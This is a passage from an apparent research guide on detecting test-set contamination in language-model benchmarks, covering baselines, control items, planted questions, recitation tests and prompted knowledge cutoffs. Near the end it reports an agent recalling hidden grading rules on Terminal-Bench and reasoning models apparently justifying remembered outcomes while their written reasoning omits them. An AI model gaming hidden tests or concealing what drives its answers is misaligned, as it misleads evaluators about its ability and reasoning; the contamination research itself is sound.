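Selection isn't always innocent, because a team that picks a scheme by its test score has used information about the test. McLachlan and colleagues would have done the same if they had chosen eight genes because eight gave the lowest error. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) criticises definitions of contamination that leave out this kind of selection. But an excess that comes from selection doesn't show that any of the 20 models knew the answers.

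### Stronger models and badly tuned baselines

If an evaluator has no reference that matches the stand-in in size and training, they can plot several clean models' scores against their training compute and check whether the stand-in still scores above the trend.

Even at equal compute, the developer may have tuned the stand-in more carefully. Research on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training, shows how much tuning can matter. Several teams have reported new optimizers that train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives, tuning each separately, on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Many earlier comparisons had used a standard AdamW recipe, and changing only its learning rate made training up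 to twice as fast for a 100-million-parameter model. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

Giving both systems identical settings can still leave one of them poorly tuned. The optimizer Lion, for example, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW worked best with about 0.1. Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse late in training. To rule out poor tuning, the evaluator should give the baseline as many tuning attempts as the stand-in had, choose the settings on data other than the test, and compare the models after training is finished.

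### Easier items

When both systems answer the same questions, neither has an easier test. One test may be easier if the baseline comes from different questions, such as ones written after the model's knowledge cutoff. Forecasting studies face this problem whenever they compare earlier events with later ones.

ConStat, the method that Dekoninck and colleagues developed, uses other models to measure the difference in difficulty. They score about 20 reference models on both the suspect benchmark and a similar one, such as a rephrased version, and fit a curve $H$ that converts a score on the similar benchmark into an expected score on the suspect one. The excess for a model $M$ is

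$$\delta = S_{\text{suspect}}(M) - H\big(S_{\text{similar}}(M)\big)$$

In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the similar benchmark, which the curve converts to an expected 37% on the suspect one. The model actually scores 72%, so the excess is 35 points. Comparing 72 with 60 directly would have given an excess of only 12 points, because the suspect benchmark is harder.

The reference models don't all have to be clean, since contaminated ones make ConStat less likely to flag a model. Dekoninck and colleagues tested it on 61 models they had deliberately trained on benchmark questions or rephrased versions of them. When the comparison used new questions of the same kind, ConStat flagged 98% of these models, and the best of the older methods flagged 71%. The researchers define contamination as a score that doesn't carry over to similar tests, whatever the reason, so a positive result could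 also come from practice on the benchmark's particular style.

### Practice on the task

A model can do better on a test without having seen any of its questions if its developer adds exam-style questions and answers to the training data, or chooses the mix of data by how well the resulting models do on benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied this kind of practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*.

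One study tested 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the same training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored on average 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier models. An evaluator using the older models as a baseline might have suspected that the test questions had leaked.

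Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same practice questions before testing it. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on each test and was no longer significant. The older models gained much more from the practice, as one would expect if the newer ones had already trained on many similar questions.

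They also reproduced the original gap by giving the practice to only one copy of each older model. The practised copies led the others by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Giving both groups further practice cut the lead to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

Another experiment used the science questions of ARC and the common-sense questions of HellaSwag. These tests are usually scored by which answer a model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. By this measure, newer models had no significant lead over older ones. When the researchers listed the options and had the models pick one, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Since the questions were the same, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues attribute the lead to skill at multiple choice. That argument is a little weaker because Wei and colleagues found, in experiments with Hubble, that changing the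 format can hide memorized answers. But the lead nearly disappeared after the models practiced on MMLU-style questions, and memorized ARC or HellaSwag answers wouldn't explain that.

An evaluator can give a stand-in and its baseline identical practice that contains none of the test questions. This should remove any excess in the stand-in's score that came from familiarity with the task. Most of any excess that came from memorized answers should remain, although the extra training may erase some of those answers.

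### General progress

A model can also learn part of a skill from the remaining data after examples of that skill are filtered out. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured this in models of chess, the board game Othello, molecular formulas, nested brackets and web text. In most of their experiments, they left the text in place but didn't train the model to predict the parts that exercised the skill. They then compared models with equal background loss, which is the prediction error on everything else, so that a difference in the skill couldn't come from one model being better at prediction in general.

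A stricter version of the chess experiment used training games in which no check ever occurred. Replaying the training data through a chess program confirmed this. The models then had to respond to the first check in new games. In 65% to 68% of games, they ranked the move the player had made above every other legal reply. Models that had trained on games with checks did so in 68% to 71%.

The 65% would look like a leak if the baseline assumed that a filtered model could only guess. But the comparison makes the filtered models look better than they are, because it ranks only legal replies and so can't show any tendency to ignore the check. In a harder test, Marosi and Antal used pairs of positions in which the same two moves swapped legality. The filtered models preferred the legal move in both positions for 65% of pairs at the smallest size and 78% at the largest, while models trained on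 checks did so for 93% to 97%.

Researchers cut documents about the programming language Rust to 3% of their normal share in the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. The model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, against 76% for an unfiltered model at the same background loss. When they resumed training on unfiltered text, the model closed half the gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch.

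Such quick recovery does not by itself show that the filter failed badly. The remaining 3% of Rust documents may have helped, but recovery was also fast in chess models that had never trained on the skill. To test whether these models would learn anything quickly, Marosi and Antal scrambled the labels of the correct replies. Models trained from scratch took about as long to learn the scrambled rule as the real one. Models that already knew the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the scrambled rule as for the real one, so their general knowledge of the game helped them with the real rule in particular.

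A relearning test therefore needs a reference that never trained on the material but has made the same general progress. The test can still detect traces of earlier training with such a reference. Chess models that had never learned to answer checks needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn how as models that had learned and then lost the ability, though both started from the same level of skill.

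The study also helps to predict how much a leaky filter would raise a score. Let $f$ be the fraction of the skill's examples that remain in training. At a given background loss, the odds that a chess model escapes check legally, rather than leaving its king in danger, are approximately

$$\text{odds}(f) = f\cdot\text{odds}(1) + (1-f)\cdot\text{odds}(0)$$

Early in training, a model with none of the examples has about 13% of the odds of a fully trained one, and by this formula a 10% leak would raise that to 22%. Later in training, the same leak would raise it from about 1.4% to 11%, so the leak is much easier to see in the better model. The formula worked without further adjustment for chess and for the capitals of countries in a 7-billion-parameter model, but for the other skills it needed parameters fitted to the data.

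### The control-item correction

Many innocent causes raise scores on all questions of a similar kind, whereas leaked answers help only with the questions that leaked. An evaluator can use this difference by testing both systems on control items, which resemble the target items but have no route by which they could have leaked. The corrected excess is

$$(S_{\text{target}}-B_{\text{target}})-(S_{\text{control}}-B_{\text{control}})$$

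where $S$ is the stand-in's score and $B$ the baseline's. Suppose that in the invented example the stand-in scores 72 on the control items and the baseline 70. The corrected excess is (66 − 61) − (72 − 70), or 3 points. The other 2 points probably reflect a generally better model.

Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci et al., 2024) uses it to estimate how much a model memorized from a batch of training text. The estimate is the model's improvement on the batch minus its improvement on text it never trained on. This assumes parallel trends, meaning that without training on the batch, the model would have improved equally on both. The control-item correction similarly assumes that without a leak, the stand-in's lead would be the same on target and control items, but the two sets don't have to be equally difficult.

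The assumption often fails near the top of the scale. If the control scores were 96 and 95, the stand-in would lead by only 1 point but make a fifth fewer errors than the baseline. On the target items, a 5-point lead means only about an eighth fewer errors. Subtracting points would then leave an apparent leak of 4 points, although the stand-in's relative advantage was larger on the controls. Control items should therefore be about as hard as the target items, or the evaluator should fit a curve as ConStat does. Control items should also have the same format and cover the same subjects, so that practice helps equally with both sets. If the control items have leaked too, the correction will hide part of the leak.

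The corrected figure needs its own significance test because it combines the noise of two comparisons. The evaluator can subtract each seed's control score from its target score and treat the difference as a single score. If these differences had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 3-point excess would give a $t$ of about 1.8, below the 2.1 needed with five seeds. The free R package *singcar* has functions for comparing one case with a small sample in this way.

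### Dose and removal

A leak should raise scores more when more of the test material enters the training data. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained an open model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, inserting benchmark questions and answers a varying number of times. Questions inserted four times raised accuracy by about 1 point, and questions inserted 144 times raised it by 19 points. Better tuning or a larger model wouldn't produce a gain that rises with the number of copies.

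An evaluator who has the training data but can't retrain the model can count how often each test question appears in the data. Widely copied questions may also be easier, for instance because they concern famous people, so the stand-in's accuracy could rise with the number of copies even without leakage. The evaluator should therefore also check whether the stand-in's lead over the clean baseline rises with the number of copies.

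An item-removal test instead checks whether the excess shrinks when suspect questions are taken out. Suppose the evaluator in the invented example finds 80 of the 1,000 questions online, with answers. The stand-in gets 75 of them right, and the clean models average 47. On the remaining 920 questions, the stand-in scores 63.6% and the clean models 61.2%. The excess has fallen from 5 points to 2.4, close to the 2-point lead on the control items. For comparison, the evaluator should also try removing 80 random questions, which would leave the excess near 5. Marosi and Antal used a similar control in chess. Withholding the moves made in check delayed the skill, but withholding the same number of random moves did not.

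Closing the suspected leakage route and scoring again, as in the civil-war reruns, gives better evidence than removing the questions posted online from the score, because those questions may differ from the rest in other ways.

### When there is no excess

With the invented figures used earlier, a leaking stand-in shows no excess 40% of the time. If innocent causes produce an excess in 5% of clean stand-ins, then finding no excess lowers the probability of leakage from 20% to about 10%.

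The leak may be too small to detect. With five seeds, a stand-in's score of 61.5 is compatible with a true advantage of almost 3 points. To claim that leakage adds less than 2 points, an evaluator has to set that limit in advance and collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

A model may also have forgotten the leaked material before the test. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that even 12 copies of a test question can stop having a significant effect after enough further training. In other cases, the model retains the material but doesn't show it when the format changes, as in Hubble.

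Control items can reveal a leak even when damage to the model cancels the gain from it. If the stand-in and the baseline both score 61 on the target items, but the stand-in scores 64 on the controls and the baseline scores 70, the corrected excess is 6 points.

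## Test questions in the training data of language models

Researchers can measure how much leaked test questions raise a score by deliberately adding some to a model's training data and comparing it with an otherwise identical model trained without them. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues did this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), using MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition mathematics problems. Most earlier experiments of this kind used multiple-choice tests, on which a model only has to rank the right option above a few wrong ones. MATH requires a written solution, and the longest reference solution is almost 2,000 tokens.

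### Copies of a mathematics test

The team trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on educational web pages. They mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test, with solutions, into the training text. The copies replaced web text, so contaminated and clean models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens. In the largest model's training text, one copy made up about 0.02% and 3,162 copies made up nearly two-thirds.

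When the training data contained ten or fewer copies of the test problems, the models solved barely more of them than otherwise identical models trained without those copies. At around 100 copies, accuracy jumped to near the maximum.

Schaeffer and colleagues then altered the problems in two ways, either rewording them but keeping the numbers, or keeping the wording but changing the numbers and therefore the answers. No model solved more than 0.04% of either version, or two problems in 5,000, even after training on 316 copies of the originals. The gains came from memorizing text rather than learning mathematics. However, the clean models couldn't solve these problems either, so the experiment doesn't show how much a leak adds when a model could have solved half of the test without it.

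A much smaller leak shows up in the loss. When developers train a series of models with more and more compute, the loss usually falls along a curve that gradually flattens. The team fitted one such curve for each number of copies:

$$L = E + C_0\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the loss on MATH's reference solutions and $C$ is the training compute. The other three numbers come from the fit. As compute grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches $E$, the irreducible loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text of the same kind. The $E$ of the clean corpus is therefore an honest baseline for every clean model in the series, including those that nobody has trained.

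With no copies of the test, $E$ was 3.594, which corresponds to giving each correct next token a probability of about 1 in 36. With 316 copies, it was 0.0347, or a probability of about 97%. Almost all the models trained with a single copy had a loss below 3.594. If the curve is right, a small model trained with one copy of the test reached a lower loss than any amount of compute could achieve on the clean corpus.

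A curve with three fitted parameters and only five clean models is weak support for that conclusion. The models span a hundredfold range of compute, and the argument extends the curve to infinity. The team also trained only one model for each combination of size and number of copies, so it is unknown how much $E$ would vary with the random seed. The limit also applies to only one collection of web pages, and a collection with more mathematics might have a lower limit. Comparing contaminated models with clean models of the same size needs no extrapolation. This comparison shows that a single copy can lower a model's loss without raising its accuracy, so an evaluator who can see the model's probabilities should compare both measures.

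Accuracy that comes from memory can also drop sharply when a model's temperature is raised. Temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one, and at zero it never does. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved accuracy in the lightly contaminated models. In the heavily contaminated ones, it cut accuracy by a factor of up to 40, to about the level of the clean models.

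A model that recites a solution has to get nearly every token right. If it has a 1% chance of straying at each token, it will complete 37% of 100-token solutions but only 2% of 400-token ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the risk usually falls as the recitation goes on, because the text so far makes the rest easier to recall. They model the loss on token $t$ as

$$\ell_t = e + A\,t^{-b}$$

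and the chance of reciting $T$ tokens as roughly $\exp(-\sum_{t=2}^{T} \ell_t)$. If $e$ is above zero, this chance shrinks exponentially with length. If $e$ is close to zero and $b$ is greater than 1, the sum stays finite and the model can recite a solution of any length. Only heavily contaminated models reached that state, and a higher temperature pushed them out of it.

The team suggests raising the sampling temperature as a quick test for contamination. Uncontaminated models also lose some accuracy at high temperatures, so the test needs one for comparison.

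They also found a fault in EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used scoring program. Until a correction in August 2025, the program rejected about 30% of MATH's own reference solutions. If an evaluator takes the baseline from an older paper and scores the suspect model with the corrected program, the difference in scores could look like a large leak.

### What later training hides

Most models get a lot more training after being trained on a leaked test. In the MATH experiment, some models trained for up to 16 times as long on fresh web text. This lowered the loss of the clean models and raised that of the heavily contaminated ones, because the test became a smaller share of their training data. The effect of longer training switched from lowering the loss to raising it at 32 copies of the test for models with 34 million parameters, and at a single copy for those with 93 million.

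Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, studied how the effect of contamination changes with further training. They took released versions of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters and trained each on another 25 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. For the contaminated versions, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test questions from GSM8K and from MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. The contaminated models' scores rose sharply and then fell back. By the end of the 25 billion tokens, there was no consistent gap between their scores and those of the uncontaminated versions.

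The researchers then gave both groups the same clean post-training, using only the official practice questions for each test. Some models had supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked solutions. Others had reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each question many times and training makes its better-scoring attempts more likely. The gap came back, exceeding 2 points in every case but one and reaching 4 points for the smallest model.

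These gaps are small compared with the noise. Kocyigit and Yildirim's 95% intervals account for the limited number of questions but not for variation between training runs. Even without that variation, their formula gives a margin of about 3.7 points either way for a model that gets about 60% of GSM8K's 1,319 questions right. No single gap is strong evidence, but nearly all of them are in the same direction, which is better evidence. The starting models may also have trained on GSM8K before the experiment, which would make the gaps smaller.

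To check whether training on the leaked questions had improved the models' general skill, the researchers also scored them on two unleaked tests, GSMPlus for mathematics and HumanEval for programming. They subtracted the contaminated models' lead on GSMPlus from their lead on GSM8K, as in the control-item correction. After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models led almost entirely on the leaked tests, and the difference between the two leads grew with model size. After reinforcement learning, they also led on the unleaked tests, but by less, and the difference shrank with model size. Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that reinforcement learning turned some of the leak into a more general skill. But GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K questions, so a model that remembers the originals may have an advantage on both tests.

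In the MATH experiment, fine-tuning lowered the test loss for models trained on fewer than ten copies of the test and raised it for models trained on more. The same fine-tuning reduced the loss on altered problems in 14 of 17 settings, so the models were learning some mathematics while forgetting the solutions they had memorized. A model trained on only five copies has few memorized solutions to forget. If a test score falls after fine-tuning on similar problems, the earlier score may have come from memory.

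An evaluator who compares two models only after pretraining could therefore miss a leak that matters in the finished product.

### Planting questions to correct a score

A developer who can't afford to train a clean twin can prepare for contamination before training starts. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that developers plant some test questions in the training data. The developer chooses the questions at random, inserts each a known number of times, and keeps others out.

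After training, the developer gives every question a memorization score, for instance from how probable the model finds its text. The planted and withheld questions show how to convert that score into a probability that a question leaked. The developer can then estimate this probability for the rest of the test, where nobody knows what leaked, and correct the total:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,p_i\,q_i + (1-p_i)\,y_i\,\big]$$

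Here $p_i$ is the probability that question $i$ leaked, $y_i$ is 1 if the model answered it correctly and 0 if not, and $q_i$ is the chance that the model would have been right without the leak. The developer estimates $q_i$ from how well another language model does on the question. Suppose the model answers a question correctly, but there is a 90% chance that the question leaked and the model would have had a 40% chance of answering it correctly without the leak. The question then counts for 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 points instead of 1.

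A simpler version leaves out $q_i$ and just gives less weight to questions that probably leaked.

Hubble's matched pairs allow a test of the method, because the standard model provides the honest baseline that the correction is meant to recover. The researchers simulated tests of 500 questions, 30% of which had leaked. These are the typical errors on MMLU, in points:

| Leaked questions | No correction | Less weight on suspects | Full formula |
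|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy ones, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard ones, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The full formula works well when a random selection of questions has leaked many times. When only easy questions leak, it lowers the score too much, because the model would have answered most of them correctly anyway. When only hard questions leak, giving them less weight makes the test easier, and even the full formula leaves an error of about 15 points. A developer who doesn't know which kinds of question leaked can't tell which row applies.

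In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) used an older method that needs no planted questions. They searched the training data for text that overlaps with test questions, then subtracted the score on the questions without overlap from the score on the whole test, and called the difference the estimated performance gain. Across 13 benchmarks and seven models, they concluded that many developers had underestimated the effect of contamination, probably because the developers' search rules missed leaked questions. Wei and Li's team tried a version that identifies suspect questions by how well the model seems to have memorized them. Its error was 2.1 points in the most heavily contaminated random tests but 7.4 points when questions had leaked only once, which was far worse than making no correction.

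Ten planted questions were enough to calibrate the simpler version, but estimating $q_i$ took several hundred. Planted Wikipedia passages often worked nearly as well as planted test questions. The simulations cover only exact copies, and paraphrased leaks might be harder to correct. Only the developer can plant text in the training data, so outsiders need other methods.

### New versions of old tests

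Outsiders can compare a model's score on an old test with its score on a newly written one. GSM1k, from 2024, is a set of new problems modelled on GSM8K. Retro-holdouts, also from 2024, are replacement test sets whose makers use statistical checks to test whether the new questions are similar enough to the old ones for a fair comparison.

More recent versions change existing tasks. In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, a set of 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark with altered requirements or starting code. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated the comparison with two models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%.

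The drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points are consistent with the models having seen the original tasks, or with developers having tuned the models to tasks of that type. But the altered tasks may be harder, and the comparison included no clean model to show by how much. Because both models attempted the same tasks, a difference between their drops would be better evidence than the drops themselves, but the drops differ by only 2.5 points on 89 tasks.

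### Gains from random rewards

Sometimes the first sign of a leak is an improvement that the training could not have taught. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with reinforcement learning. When a program checked each answer and rewarded only correct ones, as is normal, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, rose by 29.1 points. When the researchers gave rewards at random, accuracy still rose by 21.4 points.

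A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so the 21.4 points must have come from something already in the model or from how the researchers measured its performance.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the model had memorized the test. They gave it the first 60% of each problem and counted how often it wrote the rest word for word. They did the same with Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size that gains little or nothing from random rewards:

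| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions. The last two tests in the table are newer than Qwen2.5-Math, which came out in 2024. Llama's results show how much of a problem a model can complete by guessing stock phrases, and Qwen's results on the newer tests show that it isn't just unusually good at guessing. Together, these results make it very likely that Qwen had trained on much of MATH-500.

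Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the shortened problems, against 2.4% for Llama. On multiple-choice tests, correct answers to shortened questions are weak evidence of leakage. In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) trained four models on 300 of 600 questions and then tried to identify those 300. One method flagged any question that a model could answer from the question's last seven words. It scored between 51 and 71 on a 100-point scale that penalises both missed leaks and false alarms. Flagging all 600 questions would have scored 67. Another method, which asked the models to write out the answer options, scored between 82 and 100.

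To test whether the leak of MATH-500 had caused the gain, Wu and colleagues repeated the training on randomly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have seen. Qwen improved steadily with correct rewards, but its progress with random rewards was unstable, and the small gains it made on five-step problems faded on ten-step ones. Wu and colleagues took this to rule out the idea that random rewards work because Qwen is good at mathematics.

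That conclusion is too strong, because the new problems differed from MATH-500 in more than being free of leaks. They required long calculations with decimal answers instead of competition mathematics, and their reward gave partial credit for close answers. A habit that helps on competition problems might not help with long arithmetic, so random rewards could fail on the new problems whether or not MATH-500 had leaked.

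*Spurious Rewards* offers an explanation that doesn't depend on a leak. The training algorithm limits how much each token's probability can change in one update, usually to within 20% of its old value. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. Since a probability can't exceed 1, only the lower limit can have any effect. The limits therefore restrain falls in the probability of likely tokens but not rises. Under random rewards, the rises and falls would cancel out without these limits, but with them the model drifts towards whatever it already tends to write.

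For Qwen, one such tendency is to reason by writing Python code, even when it can't run the code. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from about 65% to more than 90%, and that accuracy rose along with it. Wu and colleagues accept the same account of the algorithm but think the model drifts towards memorized answers. They point out that the model's answers before and after the training shared much more wording on MATH-500 than on the random arithmetic.

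Part of the gain may come from a starting score that was too low. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format sharply reduced the untrained model's accuracy. Much of the apparent learning only brought the model back to the score it had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly criticized several papers on reinforcement learning, including the one that reported this gain. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

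Later work has not settled the matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that stronger models gain more from random rewards, even where contamination isn't an issue. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2, an open model, on strings of random tokens with random rewards. The results depended sharply on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, as they did for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The strings contained no real problems that could prompt the models to recall particular answers, so the instruction must have brought out some more general behaviour. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of this research, calls the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, models and training settings. It also notes that Qwen's gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025.

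The disagreement might be easier to resolve by comparing gains on individual problems. Qwen can complete about half of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text. If random rewards work by bringing back memorized answers, most of the gain should be on those problems. Scores should rise about as much on problems of similar difficulty whose text the model can't complete if the rewards instead encourage a useful habit.

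### Models that recite the test

*Reasoning or Memorization?* gave the model part of each problem, which leaves some room for guessing. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* used a stricter test on four base models, which have not yet had post-training. Researchers usually test a base model by showing it a few solved examples followed by a new question, and stop it once it has answered. Here they removed the stopping rule and let each model keep writing. A base model will then produce more questions in the same format, and a model that was not trained on the test questions should make them up.

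Some of the models wrote out questions from the real test. After answering one question from OpenBookQA, a science test, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced 15 more in the order in which they appear in the test file, and 14 matched exactly. On HumanEval, it reproduced the next four problems with their reference solutions and repeated the original's misspelling of "example". Because the model produced the questions in order, its training data probably contained the test file itself and not just scattered web pages that quote it. This doesn't show whether Baidu, the model's developer, included the file on purpose.

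The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, together with any answer options or accompanying passage and the correct answer. They ignored differences in capital letters and spacing but didn't accept paraphrases. For HumanEval, the model had to write the benchmark's own solution, and a different program that worked didn't count. The questions already in the prompt didn't count either. Across 20 benchmarks, they then rescored each model with every leaked question marked wrong:

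| Base model | HumanEval leaked | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE went from first place to last. It had also reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, 80.1% of GSM8K and 34.6% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

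A long exact match is strong evidence even without a clean twin, because a model that has never seen a question has almost no chance of writing it word for word. WinoGrande is an exception because its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that sees one can often work out the other. Between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande counted as leaked for each of the four models, including the two with few matches elsewhere. The researchers don't treat these matches as evidence of leakage, but they still mark the matched questions wrong when calculating the averages. WinoGrande accounts for about a third of the points DeepSeek and Hy3 lose this way.

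The rescored average is too low to serve as an honest baseline, because it assumes that a model would have failed every question it can reproduce, and many of those questions are easy. ERNIE's score on OpenBookQA falls from 98.6 to 14.2. The other three models scored between 88.4 and 95.8 without reproducing a single complete question, so ERNIE would probably have scored far above 14.2 without the leak. On the original averages, ERNIE leads DeepSeek and Hy3 by about 6 points, and some of that lead could be real ability. Its 16.6-point drop after rescoring is therefore a poor estimate of how much the leak raised its average. The formula for planted questions deals with this problem by crediting each leaked question with the chance that a clean model would have solved it.

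The result also depends heavily on the matching rule. HumanEval+ has the same 164 problems as HumanEval with more thorough checks, and its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ problems but the solutions to only 6.1%. Its rescored result is therefore 78.66 on HumanEval+ but 3.66 on HumanEval. If reproducing the question alone counted as a leak, ERNIE's overall average would fall to 60.93.

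The test can miss leaks too. Each model could write at most 256 tokens after each MMLU question but up to 4,096 after each GPQA question, so the percentages for different benchmarks aren't directly comparable. A model may also have memorized a question without writing it during the test. None of the four models reproduced a complete MATH-500 problem with its answer, but their training data may still have included MATH-500.

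### Agents that state hidden rules

An agent may have trained on a test's hidden grading checks if it states a rule found only in them. In November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated such a rule in 23.3% of its attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks for agents, while the previous version, Kimi K3, never did.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the experiment on Terminal-Bench 4.0. While working normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so on one. If the two models were equally prone to this, a difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The researchers also wrote the opening of each model's reasoning, which led it to list the instructions it had received. Kimi K3.1 Pro then included hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for Kimi K3.

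One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions don't specify how high or low each voice may go, but Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four of the ranges that the hidden test checks, as though the instructions had included them. In another task, it considered adding a step to a calculation and had a scientific reason to do so, but left it out because of an instruction that the task didn't contain. Its answer passed the hidden test.

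Some of these rules might be good guesses. Music textbooks give standard ranges for choral voices, and an experienced programmer can often predict what a test will check. The older model provides a rough baseline for guessing, but it is weaker and may guess less well. The counts come from an automatic judge and a single attempt at each task, so they will include some mistakes.

Schaeffer and Räuker used a better test to tell recall from guessing. They edited the task file to contradict one of the hidden rules, and Kimi K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule. A model that had only been guessing at sensible requirements should have followed the edited file instead.

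## Telling a model to forget, then testing it

An evaluator who asks a model about next year's events has to wait a year to score the answers. Answers about past events can be scored immediately, but a recent model has probably trained on text that reports the outcomes. If evaluators could reliably make a model forget those outcomes, they could use decades of elections, market data and scientific results as tests.

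The easiest method is to put a date in the prompt and tell the model to ignore everything that happened after it. Other methods adjust the model's output as it is generated, or change the model through unlearning.

### Prompted cutoffs

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the prompt method, which they call simulated ignorance. Their baseline is true ignorance, meaning the same model's score on events after its knowledge cutoff. They gave nine models about 470 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Roughly 200 were resolved before April 2024, the models' earliest cutoff, and the rest after January 2025, the latest. The prompt told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023, when none of the questions had been resolved.

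The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, on which lower is better. They then calculated

$$\text{gap} = \text{Brier}_{\text{after cutoff}} - \text{Brier}_{\text{before cutoff}}$$

with the instruction in force for both groups of questions. If a model really ignored what it knew, and the two groups were equally hard, the gap should be about zero.

The instruction closed 48% of the gap the models showed without it. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because models train on far more text about an election than about a company's quarterly figures.

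The models' written reasoning gave little sign of the leak. When Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning on the earlier questions, an automatic audit found that more than 98% of the answers mentioned nothing from after the date in the prompt. Three of the nine models were reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Their answers passed the audit most often, 98.8% of the time, but their gap was larger, at 0.097 against 0.067 for the other six. The paper suggests that this training rewards both following instructions and reaching the right answer, so models learn to justify a remembered outcome without mentioning it. It doesn't test that explanation, and reasoning models might instead remember more.

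A memory can be too faint to appear in the reasoning and still raise the score a lot. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as a pull on the forecast:

$$P = (1-w)\,P_{\text{honest}} + w\,Y$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, 1 or 0, and $w$ is the strength of the pull. The Brier score shrinks by a factor of $(1-w)^2$. Suppose that, without leakage, a model would give a 0.4 chance to an event that then happens, for a score of 0.36. With $w$ at one half, the forecast moves to 0.7 and the score drops to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the improvement that full knowledge of the outcome would bring.

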